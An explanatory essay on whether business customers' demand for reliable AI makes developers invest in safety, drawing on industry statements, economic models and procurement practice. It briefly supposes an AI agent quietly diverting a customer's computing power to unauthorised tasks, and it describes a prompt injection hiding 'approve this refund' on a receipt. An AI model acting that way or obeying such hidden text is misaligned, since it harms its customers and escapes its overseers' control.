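# Can business customers' demand for reliability and guarantees make AI safer?

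## The argument and the conditions it needs

Companies and public bodies that buy AI ask for much the same things as when they buy other software, including predictable behaviour, confidentiality for their data, and someone who answers for the product when it fails. Some AI developers think that this demand makes AI safer. They reason that a developer that wants revenue from businesses has to build systems that businesses can trust, so the work of making AI trustworthy pays for itself and competition pushes every developer to do more of it. How far this holds matters for policy, because dangers that customers already pay developers to reduce need less attention from governments than other dangers do.

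### Who buys AI, and on what terms

Developers, the companies that train AI models and sell access to them, serve two groups. Consumers use a chatbot for free or pay a monthly subscription. Business customers, which here include public bodies, buy under a commercial contract. Consumers are far more numerous. In late 2025, OpenAI had 800 million weekly users and more than a million business customers (Kahn, 2025, *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*).

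Some business customers want AI for their own staff. The consulting firms Deloitte and Cognizant, for example, have adopted Claude, the developer Anthropic's model family, across their whole companies. Others build a model into products they sell. The design-software company Figma uses Claude in a tool that turns typed instructions into working apps. These businesses have customers of their own, whose concerns also reach the developer. Nick Johnston, who leads strategic technology partnerships at the business-software company Salesforce, told Kahn that Salesforce's clients, especially in finance and health care, pushed it toward Anthropic because they felt Claude was more secure than its competitors.

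A consumer accepts the developer's standard terms and can do little except cancel if the product disappoints. A large business customer typically vets and chooses suppliers through a procurement process, and its lawyers and security staff can ask for promises about data, service and liability before it signs a contract. Small firms mostly sign the standard terms, as consumers do. A large customer's bill also tends to grow with use, so a single account can matter a great deal to the developer. In an extreme case reported in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), a consultant describes a client who accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month.

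Selling to consumers and selling to businesses also give developers different reasons to please the buyer. OpenAI now shows advertisements to free users of ChatGPT and to subscribers on its cheapest plan (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI*). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that consumer companies tend to sell their users' attention, which gives them an incentive to make products addictive. He also argues that focusing on businesses brings a developer's incentives on safety closer to its customers'. The difference in incentives is real enough, although Amodei has an interest in the comparison because Anthropic sells mostly to businesses.

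### Product safety and catastrophic risk

In this debate, "safety" can mean product safety or protection from catastrophic risk. Product safety is the absence of failures that hurt the customer or its users, such as a leak of confidential files, bad medical advice, or a wrong payment by an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as files, browsers and other software). Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of a society or of humanity, for instance from a model that helps someone build a biological weapon or one that escapes its developer's control. Most of that harm would be what economists call an externality, a cost or benefit of a transaction that falls on people who are not party to it.

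Developers often use the word "safety" for both preventing catastrophes and preventing more ordinary failures. When an interviewer at Stanford asked Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, what AI safety means, her answer ranged from chemical and biological weapons to child safety and election misinformation (McDowell, 2026). This broad use is partly justified because much of the engineering serves both purposes. A model that resists manipulation is harder to turn toward a bioweapon recipe and also harder to trick into revealing company secrets. But some work serves only one purpose, such as Anthropic's screening of some scientific papers on dangerous viruses out of Claude's training data, which Kahn reports. An insurer that wants help with claims letters gains nothing from that screening, and a vaccine company might even be worse off.

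### How the argument developed

The argument rests on economics older than the AI industry. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written while all three worked at OpenAI, applied it to AI. The paper starts from the standard result that buyers who know how safe each product is, and prefer the safer ones, will refuse unsafe products or pay less for them. Releasing unsafe products also damages a company's reputation and invites lawsuits and regulation. A company that expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for years therefore has a reason to invest in safety.

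They then explained why the result might not carry over to AI. Buyers cannot inspect a neural network for safety, and developers cannot measure its risks well either. Many of the harms fall on third parties. If being first is valuable, a company can also gain speed by cutting its safety work, which gives its rivals a reason to cut theirs. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but they do not compete by cutting safety in this way. Askell and colleagues attribute this to regulation, liability and market forces that together have made established industries bear more of the cost of their failures.

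Anthropic's founders, who left OpenAI at the end of 2020, built a company on the more hopeful half of this analysis. Dario Amodei had worried that market incentives could undermine safety, according to Time's 2024 profile *Inside Anthropic*. He responded by competing in that market to start a "race to the top", in which rivals would have to match Anthropic's safety practices to keep up. The commercial side seems to have come later. Amodei told Kahn that the founders began with no idea how they would make money, then found "synergies" between safety research and the models companies wanted to buy. "Businesses value trust and reliability," he said.

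Daniela Amodei has made the claim more strongly, but with a qualification. In the interview that McDowell published, she said that most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, which do not want models that hallucinate or produce harmful outputs. She said safety and sales were "100% in alignment" until "pretty recently", but now conflict over timing because model capabilities grow faster than developers can work out the risks. Her example was Project Glasswing, under which Anthropic withheld a model with strong hacking abilities from general sale to allow time to patch vulnerable software. Business customers wanted the model anyway, which added pressure to release it earlier, and she called it "uncomfortable" to refuse them.

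Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, has made the same argument as Anthropic. In a December 2025 podcast, he spoke of "good commercial pressure to be responsible", according to an unofficial transcript on Versolexis. He said that a company renting an agent will want to know what limits the developer has set on it, and that "cowboy operations" will lose the business. He immediately made an exception for rogue actors and people who build on open-source models, neither of whom need a corporate client. According to a summary in the newsletter The AI Corner, he said in a 2026 London lecture that banks will demand hard guarantees about agents and data because a failure could cost them a billion dollars overnight. But in the same lecture, partly transcribed in *The Future of AI* (2026), he also described a prisoner's dilemma in which no developer wants a catastrophe, yet someone can always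 make money by breaking an agreed standard. He said governments therefore have to be involved.

The most formal version of the argument is in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its planned public share sale. The prospectus says that business customers have heightened expectations of safety and that Anthropic's focus on safety may draw them to its products. It also warns investors that caution can lose the company business. This is good evidence of what Anthropic expects its customers to want, but weaker evidence of why they buy, because the prospectus says only that the focus on safety "may" attract them. The evidence also mostly concerns product safety. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the prospectus, found that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and treats aligning AI with human intentions mostly as an ordinary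 product matter. Mowshowitz thinks the company is playing down both the danger and its own willingness to make sacrifices for safety in order to sound like a normal business.

The argument also has support from outside the industry. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, told the ethics committee of Canada's House of Commons that the supposed tension between safety and productivity is an industry talking point. In his testimony, available on openparliament.ca, he called the two "the same thing", arguing that the main barrier to wider use of AI is that people do not trust it. He wants developers to build tools for specific purposes and prove that they serve those purposes reliably. He also wants an independent authority to test AI systems before they go on sale, which suggests that he does not expect buyers' distrust to be enough to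 make AI safe.

By September 2026, Dario Amodei did not seem to think that business customers' purchases were enough to bring other AI developers into line. At Salesforce's annual conference that month, he called on the industry to invest more in safety and to "set standards for everyone", Kelly (2026) reported in *Dreamforce 2026 showed AI safety is the new big tech battleground*. His audience was full of business customers. If he had thought their purchases were enough, he would have had little reason to ask for common standards.

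### Five conditions

For the demands of business customers to make AI safer for everyone, five things have to be true:

1. The buyer bears the cost of failures.
2. The buyer can tell safer suppliers from less safe ones.
3. The buyer pays more for the safer system, or switches to it.
4. The developer responds by changing the system.
5. The change also lowers the risks that matter to other people.

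Any of these can fail while the other four hold.

Sometimes an unsafe product mostly harms people other than its buyer. Askell and colleagues give the example of software that estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. If the software is biased, it harms defendants much more than the authority that bought it. Even with perfect information about every product on the market, that authority could have little financial reason to choose a fairer one.

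A bank that expects to lose money from a rogue agent has every reason to choose a safe one, but may be unable to tell which agents are safe. It can wait to see which suppliers' systems fail, but Askell and colleagues point out that waiting leaves buyers and the public exposed in the meantime, and it doesn't help when the first failure is irreversible. Advertising doesn't solve the problem either. According to Fortune (2026), airlines stopped using the word "safe" after a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988, because naming a fear about your own product does more harm than keeping quiet. An AI developer that talks constantly about danger may put off the cautious customers it hopes to attract. Buyers need some evidence of safety that doesn't come from the supplier's own marketing.

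A buyer with good evidence may still choose on price. Kahn wrote that at the end of 2025 most business customers were willing to pay extra for slightly better accuracy on important tasks, though he expected that this could change as the gap between models narrowed. He also thought that Claude was winning customers largely because it did better at the tasks they cared about, especially coding. Paying more for better code does not show that a customer would pay more for safety. By June 2026 concern about costs had grown, and Matt Rogers, chief executive of Mill, told Axios that the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models was "existential".

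The developer's response is the hardest part to observe, because a developer can give a nervous customer a reassuring document and leave the model unchanged. It is also easy to credit customers with safety work that the developer would have done without them. In November 2023 OpenAI's board offered Dario Amodei the post of chief executive, or a merger with Anthropic, and he declined both. Dubach, in *Two Anthropics*, reads the refusal as a sacrifice that signalled a sincere commitment to safety. If Dubach is right, part of Anthropic's spending on safety reflects its founders' convictions and is weak evidence of how demand would affect a developer with different ones. Amodei's own remarks also suggest that customers do not pay for all of this work. In February 2026 he said that Anthropic was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and that its safety work made this harder, as Quiroz-Gutierrez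 reported. If customers were paying for all of that work, it would relieve the pressure.

Customers' demand for reliability protects the public only if work that a developer does solely for reliability also reduces catastrophic risk. A developer could make its agents excellent at following a customer's instructions and do nothing to stop a malicious customer from giving harmful ones. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, argues that many of the steps Anthropic took against catastrophic risk also made its models more reliable and controllable, which most businesses value. This may well be true, but it shows only that a developer already worried about catastrophe can sell some of the results of its safety work.

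### Why a customer might not care about catastrophe

A bank that buys AI cares whether the system leaks its data, but as a customer it has almost no reason to care whether its supplier is more likely than a rival to cause a global disaster. The bank would suffer from such a disaster along with everyone else, whichever supplier it chose.

Suppose that choosing the safer of two suppliers lowers the chance of a ten-trillion-dollar catastrophe by one in a million. That choice would be worth $10 million to the world as a whole, but only $100 to a bank that would bear one hundred-thousandth of the damage. The bank would therefore have no commercial reason to pay more than $100 extra for the safer system. Companies neglect their greenhouse gas emissions for the same reason.

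One answer to this is that even a purely selfish business wants to avoid the economic turmoil that a badly misaligned and capable AI would cause. That is true, but the objection still holds because the bank's own purchase barely changes the chance of turmoil. Askell and colleagues note in a footnote that companies will not treat a failure as an externality if it also harms them or their customers, but may still give it too little weight.

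The second answer is stronger. Product safety and catastrophic risk are hard to separate in practice, because some behaviour is both a nuisance to customers and a warning sign of catastrophe. Suppose an AI agent quietly diverts a customer's computing power to run tasks that nobody authorised. This would alarm anyone worried about loss of control, and it also gives the customer a higher bill and a slower service. The customer will prefer a supplier that can show its models do not behave this way, so its selfish demand reduces a risk to other people. The same reasoning does not help with the bioweapon recipe, which costs the bank no money.

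Even where the two overlap, a developer that wins contracts because its product is reliable has a reason to keep the technique behind that reliability from its rivals. If the technique would also help prevent a catastrophe, the public is better off when every developer has it. A customer that cared about the public would therefore reward a supplier for publishing its safety research as well as for doing it. Few customers have a commercial reason to do that. A bank, for example, gains very little when its supplier's competitors become safer.

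## How a buyer's losses become a developer's safety spending

If a company's chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, the company may lose money and goodwill while the developer that trained the model loses nothing. Such losses can fund safer AI only if they affect what the developer earns. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyzes how this could happen when one developer sells to several competing companies. The developer has a reason to invest in safety because the companies will pay more for a safer model. But it collects only part of what the extra safety is worth to them, so it may invest too little. The paper is theoretical and uses no data from real companies, so numerical examples can only illustrate how its argument works.

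### The four stages

Tsoy's example is a group of travel agencies that each want a chatbot to deal with customers. The chatbot cuts their costs, but it might give unqualified legal advice when someone asks about cancelling a booking. Events then run in four stages:

1. The developer decides how much safety training to give its model, for instance by collecting examples of good and bad answers.
2. The developer bargains with each buyer separately over the fee for using the model.
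3. Each buyer decides how much safety training to add for its own purposes, perhaps using its own customers' questions.
4. The buyers compete with each other, each choosing how much to sell.

Everyone looks ahead, so in stage 1 the developer knows that a safer model will mean fewer accidents for each buyer, or less training to pay for, and therefore a larger gain to bargain over in stage 2. The fee covers the developer's computing costs plus a share φ (phi) of that gain, where φ is the developer's bargaining power. If φ is one half and a safer model is worth an extra $1 million to a buyer, the fee rises by $500,000. A buyer's losses therefore lower the developer's fee even if nobody sues the developer or thinks worse of it after an accident.

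### How much safety a buyer wants

Tsoy writes a buyer's cost of producing one unit of its product as

c = a + b/n^β

In this formula, n is the total amount of safety training done on the buyer's version of the model, by both the developer and the buyer. The term a is the cost that would remain even with unlimited safety training, and b is the extra cost of accidents when the model has only the safety it started with (n = 1). The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly accidents become rarer as training increases. If β = 1, doubling the training halves the accidents. The formula's shape comes from scaling laws, the finding that a model's errors tend to fall smoothly and predictably as its training data grows.

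A buyer keeps adding training until one more unit would cost more than it saves. The total it aims for is

k_m = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

where λ (lambda) is the price the buyer pays for a unit of training, and A is the profit it loses for each dollar added to its cost per product. Multiplying b by A therefore gives the profit that accidents would cost the buyer if nobody did any further safety training.

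Suppose that accidents would cost a buyer $10 million, that a unit of training costs $1,000, and that β = 1. Then bA/λ is 10,000 and the target is its square root, 100 units. With that much training, accidents cost the buyer only $100,000. Larger losses lead to more safety, but less than proportionally. If a regulator quadruples the penalty for every accident, b quadruples but the target only doubles, to 200 units, which halves the number of accidents.

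### Why the developer spends too little

The developer's training reaches every buyer, but it suits each one less well than training on that buyer's own data. In Tsoy's model, d units of the developer's general training are worth only d^ρ units of a buyer's own, where ρ (rho) lies between 0 and 1. If ρ is one half, 25 units of the developer's training are worth 5 of the buyer's own.

Suppose ten buyers each have a target of 100, a unit of training costs the developer the same as it costs them, and φ and ρ are both one half. Each buyer pays a flat subscription on top of the developer's computing costs. The developer then stops training at 6.25 units. One more unit would save each buyer about 0.2 units of its own training, or 2 units in total. The developer would collect half of this saving, which only just covers the cost of the extra unit.

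The combined earnings of the developer and its buyers would be highest if the developer continued to 25 units, where one more unit saves the buyers exactly what it costs. In general, the developer chooses (mφρ)^(1/(1−ρ)) units, where m is the number of buyers and φ is the developer's share of the gain. Combined earnings are highest at (mρ)^(1/(1−ρ)) units, which is the same formula without φ.

| | Developer's own choice | Joint optimum |
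|---|---|---|
| Units of training by the developer | 6.25 | 25 |
| Worth to each buyer, in units | 2.5 | 5 |
| Units that each buyer adds | 97.5 | 95 |
| Total for each buyer | 100 | 100 |
| Combined spending on training | $980,250 | $974,000 |

(The developer's figures include one unit of safety that the model has from the start and that costs nothing.)

Each buyer tops up to the same total of 100 in both cases, so the shortfall does not make anyone's chatbot less safe here. It wastes $6,250, because ten buyers each pay for training that the developer could have done once for all of them. The buyers would gain by jointly paying the developer to do more, but they don't, because each bargains alone after the developer has already invested.

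The developer does not react to the accident penalty while buyers are topping up. If the penalty quadruples, the buyers' target rises to 200, but the developer still stops at 6.25. It can charge buyers only for the training it saves them, and the price of that training has not changed. The buyers therefore pay for the whole increase in safety themselves. This counts against the claim that customers' fear of accidents makes developers invest, although in practice many buyers are probably in a different position.

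### When the shortfall lowers safety

Once buyers stop adding to the developer's work, nobody fixes what the developer leaves undone. According to Tsoy's formulas, buyers can stop because the developer has many of them. Each buyer adds to the developer's return on the same training, so with enough buyers the developer goes beyond the level they would have aimed for on their own. With bA/λ held at 10,000, this takes more than 400 buyers.

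Far fewer buyers are needed if the developer's general training carries over well to particular uses. With ten buyers and ρ = 0.9, the developer does all the work and gives each buyer the equivalent of 160 units, well above the old target of 100. A developer that collected all of its buyers' gain would provide 222. The buyers are safer than in the first example, but because the developer collects only part of the gain, they now lose safety as well as money.

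Buyers also stop adding their own training when it is too expensive. A small travel agency, for example, may have no engineers who could retrain a model. Suppose, with ρ back at one half, that a unit of training costs the buyers at least twenty times what it costs the developer. They add nothing, and the developer's work gives each of them only about 29 units. Accidents then cost each buyer about $340,000 instead of $100,000. In this case, a higher penalty does make the developer do more, and quadrupling it raises the 29 units to 46. So a buyer's losses influence the developer most when the buyer depends on the developer for its safety.

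Real customers have other ways to protect themselves, such as filtering a chatbot's answers or having staff review them. A bank's filter on its own chatbot protects the bank and its clients, whereas safety training in the underlying model can benefit anyone who uses that model, including consumers who pay nothing. So even when the bank ends up equally safe, it matters to people outside the sale whether the developer does 6.25 units or 25.

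### Competition, fees and minimum standards

Competition between buyers generally makes them invest more in safety than would maximise their industry's profits. A travel agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals, and it ignores what the rivals lose. Tsoy uses a number from 0 to 1, γ (gamma), to measure how interchangeable the firms' products are. If γ is one half, the ten buyers' target is 100, but a target of 50 would maximise their combined profits. The best target rises to about 97 when it also counts what the buyers' own customers gain from cheaper products. On this measure, competition produces nearly the right amount of safety, but the measure leaves out any harm to customers that the firms do not pay for.

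More competitors can mean less safety, because each firm then has a smaller business and so less to lose from higher costs. With twenty firms instead of ten in the same market, the target falls from 100 to about 77. The effect reverses once there are so many firms that the developer does all the safety training, because each new buyer then adds to the developer's return.

The developer's choice also depends on the type of fee. Developers often charge by the token, a small chunk of text. This raises the buyer's cost for each extra sale, so the buyer sells less and has a smaller gain to share. If γ is one half, switching from flat subscriptions to token fees lowers the developer's choice from 6.25 units to about 4.1. Since large business customers' bills usually grow with use, the flat-fee example probably overstates the developer's incentives.

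A government could instead require a minimum level of safety. If the minimum applies to the buyers' finished products, a standard below 100 changes nothing in the example, while a standard of 120 makes every buyer top up to 120. If it applies to the developer's model, a standard that forces the developer from 6.25 units to 25 leaves each buyer's total at 100, but it saves the buyers $12,500 between them and costs the developer $6,250. To raise the total, the government would have to demand more than 10,000 units from the developer, because when ρ is one half, 10,000 units are worth only 100 to each buyer. Neither kind of standard makes products less safe in this economic model, but a very strict one could lead buyers to give up AI or drive the developer out of the market.

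Tsoy also considers making the developer liable for accidents. If the law only moves part of the buyers' existing liability to the developer, safety spending stays the same, because the developer raises its fees to cover what it expects to pay. Adding new liability on top of what buyers already bear can raise safety spending if training prevents most accidents. If most accidents are unavoidable, the added liability mainly makes the business less profitable and can reduce safety spending.

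### How a weak rule can backfire

Other economic models are less reassuring about minimum standards. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study a developer and a specialist company that adapts the developer's AI model for a particular use. The two companies share revenue, which rises with the safety of the finished product. Each company's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds.

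In the simplest example, with revenue split equally, the developer brings safety to 0.25 and the specialist adds another 0.25, for a total of 0.5. Now suppose that a regulator requires the specialist's product to reach 0.49, slightly below its current level. The developer can now contribute nothing, knowing that the specialist will do all the work because it cannot sell a product below 0.49. The specialist's profit falls from 0.1875 to about 0.005, which is still better than leaving the market. The developer's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.245, and the product's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49.

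The drop in safety is tiny in this example, but Laufer and colleagues prove that in this kind of model, some weak standard on the specialist alone will always reduce safety unless one of the two companies takes all the revenue.

Setting standards for both companies can work much better. If the developer has to reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, safety doubles to 1 and each company's profit rises to 0.25. Both prefer this outcome, but they could not rely on each other to reach it without regulation, because the specialist would have gained by doing less than it promised once the developer had done its part. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why companies sometimes call for regulation of their own industry.

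Tsoy finds no such backfiring and attributes the difference to the earlier paper's simpler treatment of safety costs, competition and bargaining. The buyer's reaction when the developer cuts its safety work seems to matter most. Without a rule, the specialist in the earlier model adds the same 0.25 whatever the developer has done. A developer that does less therefore has a less safe product and lower revenue, and the weak rule removes this penalty. Tsoy's buyers already make up for any cut by raising safety to their own target, so a rule below that target gives the developer no new way to save.

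Both reactions are plausible. A bank that keeps testing and correcting a chatbot until its failure rate is acceptable behaves like the buyers in the newer model. A small company that puts the same standard filter on any AI system it buys is closer to the specialist in the older one. If most customers are like the small company, a government that regulates only the businesses using AI should worry that developers will have too little reason to make their systems safer.

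### What the model leaves out

The main version of Tsoy's model has only one developer, so buyers cannot leave for a safer rival. An appendix sketches a market with several developers. Buyers pair up with developers, possibly at random, and then bargain down their fees by threatening to go elsewhere, but safety spending does not change. However, no buyer in this sketch chooses a developer because its AI is safer, and Anthropic's "race to the top" is supposed to work mainly through such choices. Where a good safety record wins contracts, developers may have a stronger incentive to spend on safety than Tsoy's model implies.

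The assumption that accidents do the developer no direct harm probably also makes the model too pessimistic. A developer whose AI causes a public scandal may lose customers who were not involved.

Other assumptions limit the model to fairly ordinary failures. It assumes that accident costs are small compared with the buyer's business, so it is a poor guide to the billion-dollar overnight loss that Hassabis thinks banks will want guarantees against. Tsoy also explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. There is little reason to expect the chance of a catastrophe to fall along the same smooth curve as the rate of bad travel advice, and most of the harm would be to people whose losses aren't part of the buyer's costs. The model therefore supports a claim about product safety but doesn't directly support the claim that business demand prevents catastrophes.

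### When buyers cannot see how safe a model is

In Tsoy's model, buyers know how safe the developer's AI is when they bargain over the fee. If they didn't, the fee could not rise with safety, and the developer would earn nothing back from spending more on it.

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) uses second-hand cars to show how much damage this kind of ignorance can do. Suppose the quality of cars ranges evenly from 0 to 2. Each car is worth its quality to its owner and 1.5 times that to a buyer, so every car has a price at which both sides would gain from a sale. But only the owner knows how good the car is. At a price of 1, owners will offer only cars worth less than 1 to them. The average car on offer is then worth 0.5 to its owner and 0.75 to a buyer, so nobody will pay 1. If the price drops to 0.75, owners withdraw the better cars, and the average one left is worth only about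 0.56 to a buyer. At every price, the average car on offer is worth less to a buyer than the price, so no cars sell.

Unlike people buying a used car, AI customers can see much of what they are getting. They can check whether a model writes good code, so they will keep buying it even if they cannot judge its safety. But a developer, unlike a used car's owner, can also change the quality of what it sells. If careful and careless developers get the same price, a careful one can save money by cutting safety work its customers cannot see. A car's owner also knows whether it is a lemon, whereas AI developers cannot measure the risks of their own systems well, as Askell and colleagues pointed out. Even an honest developer may therefore be unable to tell its customers how safe its system is.

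Akerlof described several institutions that reduce the problem. A guarantee moves the risk of poor quality from the buyer to the seller. A brand name lets disappointed customers retaliate by avoiding the company's other products. Licences, like those of doctors, show that someone else has checked the seller's competence. Certificates and audits serve a similar purpose for AI suppliers.

### Reputation as a bond

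Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when the threat of losing customers is enough to keep a company honest without help from the courts. Buyers in their model cannot judge quality before they buy, but they find out afterwards and tell everyone else, so a company that cheats loses all its future sales of high-quality goods.

Even this is not enough in a fully competitive market, where the price of a good product only just covers the cost of making it. An honest company then earns only a normal return on its money, which it could get in another business, so losing its customers does not hurt it. It can earn more by selling a poor product at the price of a good one until customers notice.

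Buyers therefore have to pay honest companies a premium. The future profits from that premium work like a bond that a company forfeits if it cheats. The company will stay honest if one period of cheating would earn it less than (1 + r)/r times its profit from one period of honest sales, where r is the interest rate. At an interest rate of 5%, the multiple is 21, so a developer that earned $10 million a year from the premium would cheat only if it expected to make more than $210 million from a year of cheating.

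Klein and Leffler expected competition to make companies spend the premium on things that lose their value when customers leave. Advertising, for example, can reassure customers even if it doesn't mention quality, because it shows how much the company has at stake. Such advertising might suit AI developers better than talking about danger. Specialised equipment that is hard to resell also works as a bond. Developers' spending on training models is similar, because they can recover most of it only if customers keep paying.

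AI has other features that should make reputation work fairly well. Business customers pay for it continuously, so a developer that cheats has little time to profit before customers can leave. Demand is also growing, so a developer has more future profit to lose by cheating. Klein and Leffler found that frequent purchases and growing demand reduce the premium buyers need to pay.

The weak point is the assumption that buyers discover poor quality and tell each other. A customer will soon notice if an agent pays the wrong supplier, but may never notice a model leaking small amounts of confidential data. A customer that does notice the leak may prefer not to tell its competitors. Dangers that have not yet caused harm are even harder to discover through ordinary use.

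Not every customer has to be vigilant, though. *Quality-Ensuring Profits*, a later extension of the theory, shows that companies may maintain quality to keep a group of customers who can recognise it. The same can happen if all customers spot flaws only some of the time. If fifty banks test a model thoroughly before buying it, thousands of smaller firms may benefit without testing it themselves. This depends on the banks being an important source of revenue and on the developer selling everyone much the same model. A developer that could give the banks a safer version would have less reason to protect the smaller firms.

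Price competition can also weaken the bond. If customers switch to whichever model is cheapest, as Rogers feared when he spoke to Axios, developers will have smaller profits to lose by cutting corners. Klein and Leffler's reasoning implies that customers who cannot judge safety should be suspicious of a very low price, because it leaves the seller with little reason to protect its reputation. A developer that is running out of money also has little to lose. If customers knew exactly when it would close, they would expect it to cheat in its final period and would refuse to pay a premium then. That would remove its reason to be honest in the period before, and so on back to the present. Uncertainty about when the company will close can prevent this.

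Klein and Leffler thought contracts could ensure quality better than reputation where the parties can describe quality precisely and an outsider, such as a judge, can check it. Where contracts are expensive to write or enforce, and a company could gain a great deal by cheating, they thought government minimum standards might cost less. A promise to delete a customer's data within thirty days is fairly easy to put in a contract, but it is much harder to define what would break a promise that an agent will always use good judgement. A customer who wants that second promise has to rely more on the developer's reputation.

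## How buyers check a supplier before signing

Large customers can investigate a developer before they sign instead of relying on its reputation alone, and the developer can lose the sale if the results are poor. Suppose a bank operating in the United States and Europe wants an AI agent to answer customers' questions about card payments and refund small disputed charges. The agent could leak account details, pay refunds to fraudsters or give customers wrong information. The bank will typically send a security questionnaire, ask for certificates, run a pilot, negotiate a contract and ask a committee to approve the purchase. The bank will learn much more from these checks about how the developer protects data than about how the agent will behave.

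The bank has probably ruled out most suppliers before it starts checking them. In HG Insights' *2026 B2B Buying Disconnect Report*, 83% of technology buyers had shortlisted three products or fewer, and 79% had already heard of the product they eventually bought when they began their research, so a little-known developer may never get the chance to show that its model is safer.

### The security questionnaire

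The bank's security team sends each supplier a long list of questions. Many banks, insurers and hospitals start from a shared template, the SIG (Standardized Information Gathering) questionnaire. According to the engineering blog tianpan.co (2026), the template now has sections on AI, with topics such as training data, model risk and incident handling. Suppliers used to complete the short version in an afternoon and now need two weeks, because each AI question goes to someone who has never had to answer it before.

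Buyers' questions have also become more specific. Computer Weekly's *Security pros should prepare for tough questions on AI in 2026* expects customers to ask a supplier to describe its AI controls, including where data goes and how humans oversee the system, instead of asking only whether it uses AI.

The developer replies with written answers, supported by internal policies, diagrams of where data travels and often a model card, which describes a model's intended uses, test results and known limitations. This can expose missing safeguards. The anonymous guide stateofai.pages.dev lists questions about how suppliers prevent prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the AI reads, such as a fraudster's "approve this refund" in tiny print on a receipt. A developer with no defence against this would struggle to answer well. The list also includes a question about how the developer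 notifies customers when it changes a model. If it doesn't notify them, the bank's tests could go out of date without the bank knowing.

The obvious weakness is that the developer writes the answers itself. It knows where it stores data and would take a legal risk by lying, so the bank can partly trust that answer. But the developer may not know how often a new kind of attack would succeed.

### SOC 2 reports and ISO/IEC 42001 certificates

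The bank asks for evidence from outside auditors so that it doesn't have to take the developer's word for everything. The most common kind is a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion under standards from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). The auditor examines a supplier's controls over customer data and whether they work in practice (Journal of Accountancy, 2026). A control is a routine safeguard, such as cancelling employees' passwords on the day they leave. To test that control, the auditor might pick 25 former employees and check whether each one's password was cancelled on the day they left.

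A "Type 1" report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A "Type 2" report also covers how they worked over a period of months, so it is more useful to a customer. Every SOC 2 report covers security, but the supplier decides whether to add other subjects, such as privacy or the accuracy of its processing. Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick-turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* stresses that the report is not a certification. The bank has to read the report to learn what the auditor covered and which controls failed.

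A SOC 2 report could reveal that too many of the developer's staff can read the bank's prompts. It does not measure how often the agent refunds the wrong person or gives bad advice, which can happen even when the servers are secure.

ISO/IEC 42001 is more relevant because it deals specifically with AI. Two international standards bodies published it in December 2023, and tianpan.co describes it as the first AI management standard that organisations can be certified against. To earn a certificate, a developer has to show an outside auditor that it has an AI policy and specific people responsible for it, assesses the risks of its systems, including their effects on people, and regularly reviews its own work. Some customers now list the certificate as preferred or required.

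The standard sets no maximum error rate. A developer could decide after a proper review that its agent may mishandle one refund in fifty, record the decision and keep its certificate. The certificate is still useful to the bank, because a developer with no process for assessing risks will probably miss more of them. But two developers whose documented processes look equally good can sell models that behave very differently.

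Certificates and audits can reduce Akerlof's problem of hidden quality only if careless suppliers can't get them as easily as careful ones. The company under audit pays the auditor and usually wants to pass quickly. Sean Linton, who chairs the AICPA's working group on SOC 2, warned in Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of 'Fast and Easy' Threaten SOC Credibility* that speed may be reducing the quality and objectivity of these reports.

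The most serious allegations so far concern Delve, a start-up that automates compliance work. In March 2026, the anonymous author deepdelver accused it in *Delve* of inventing evidence and sending clients to audit firms that approved reports without real checks. The allegations involve 493 nearly identical reports, according to Sacra's *$300M/year SOC 2 for AI*. Delve denies wrongdoing. It says that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions and that its supposedly pre-filled evidence was standard templates, according to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026). If the allegations are true, hundreds of companies may be relying on reports that are poor evidence of their suppliers' security.

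The AICPA has responded with closer supervision. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes a plan to give earlier contact and more guidance to the people who inspect SOC 2 auditors, starting in June 2026. In October the AICPA proposed an update to the SOC 2 criteria, with comments open until mid-January, according to Journal of Accountancy. AICPA's *Audit & Assurance* page also announced an AI assurance service with AIUC, a company that certifies and insures AI agents. Demand for evidence about AI has therefore reached auditors, though the standard SOC 2 report still concerns data.

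### The pilot

The pilot is the only routine check in which the bank sees the agent at work. For a few weeks, the bank might let the agent handle real disputes while staff approve every refund. The developer provides access, technical help and perhaps its own test results. Business buyers in a survey published by Fortune (2026) wanted to see a product work on their own messy data before committing. They had almost no tolerance for errors in finance, legal work and compliance.

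A pilot should expose common mistakes, such as confusing two shops with similar names. It can also expose behaviour the paperwork leaves out. In September 2026 it emerged that ZCode, a coding tool from the Chinese developer Zhipu, was packaging users' files and uploading them to the cloud by default, according to 张's *AI越来越聪明，大模型却要为安全买单了* (2026) on the business site Huxiu. A customer monitoring its network traffic during a pilot could have noticed the uploads.

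Rare failures are much harder to find. If the agent handles 1,000 disputes without a serious error, the bank can be 95% confident only that the true error rate is below about 0.3%. At a million disputes a year, that could still mean up to about 3,000 serious errors. To be equally confident of having fewer than ten a year, the bank would need about 300,000 cases without a serious error, more than most pilots could provide.

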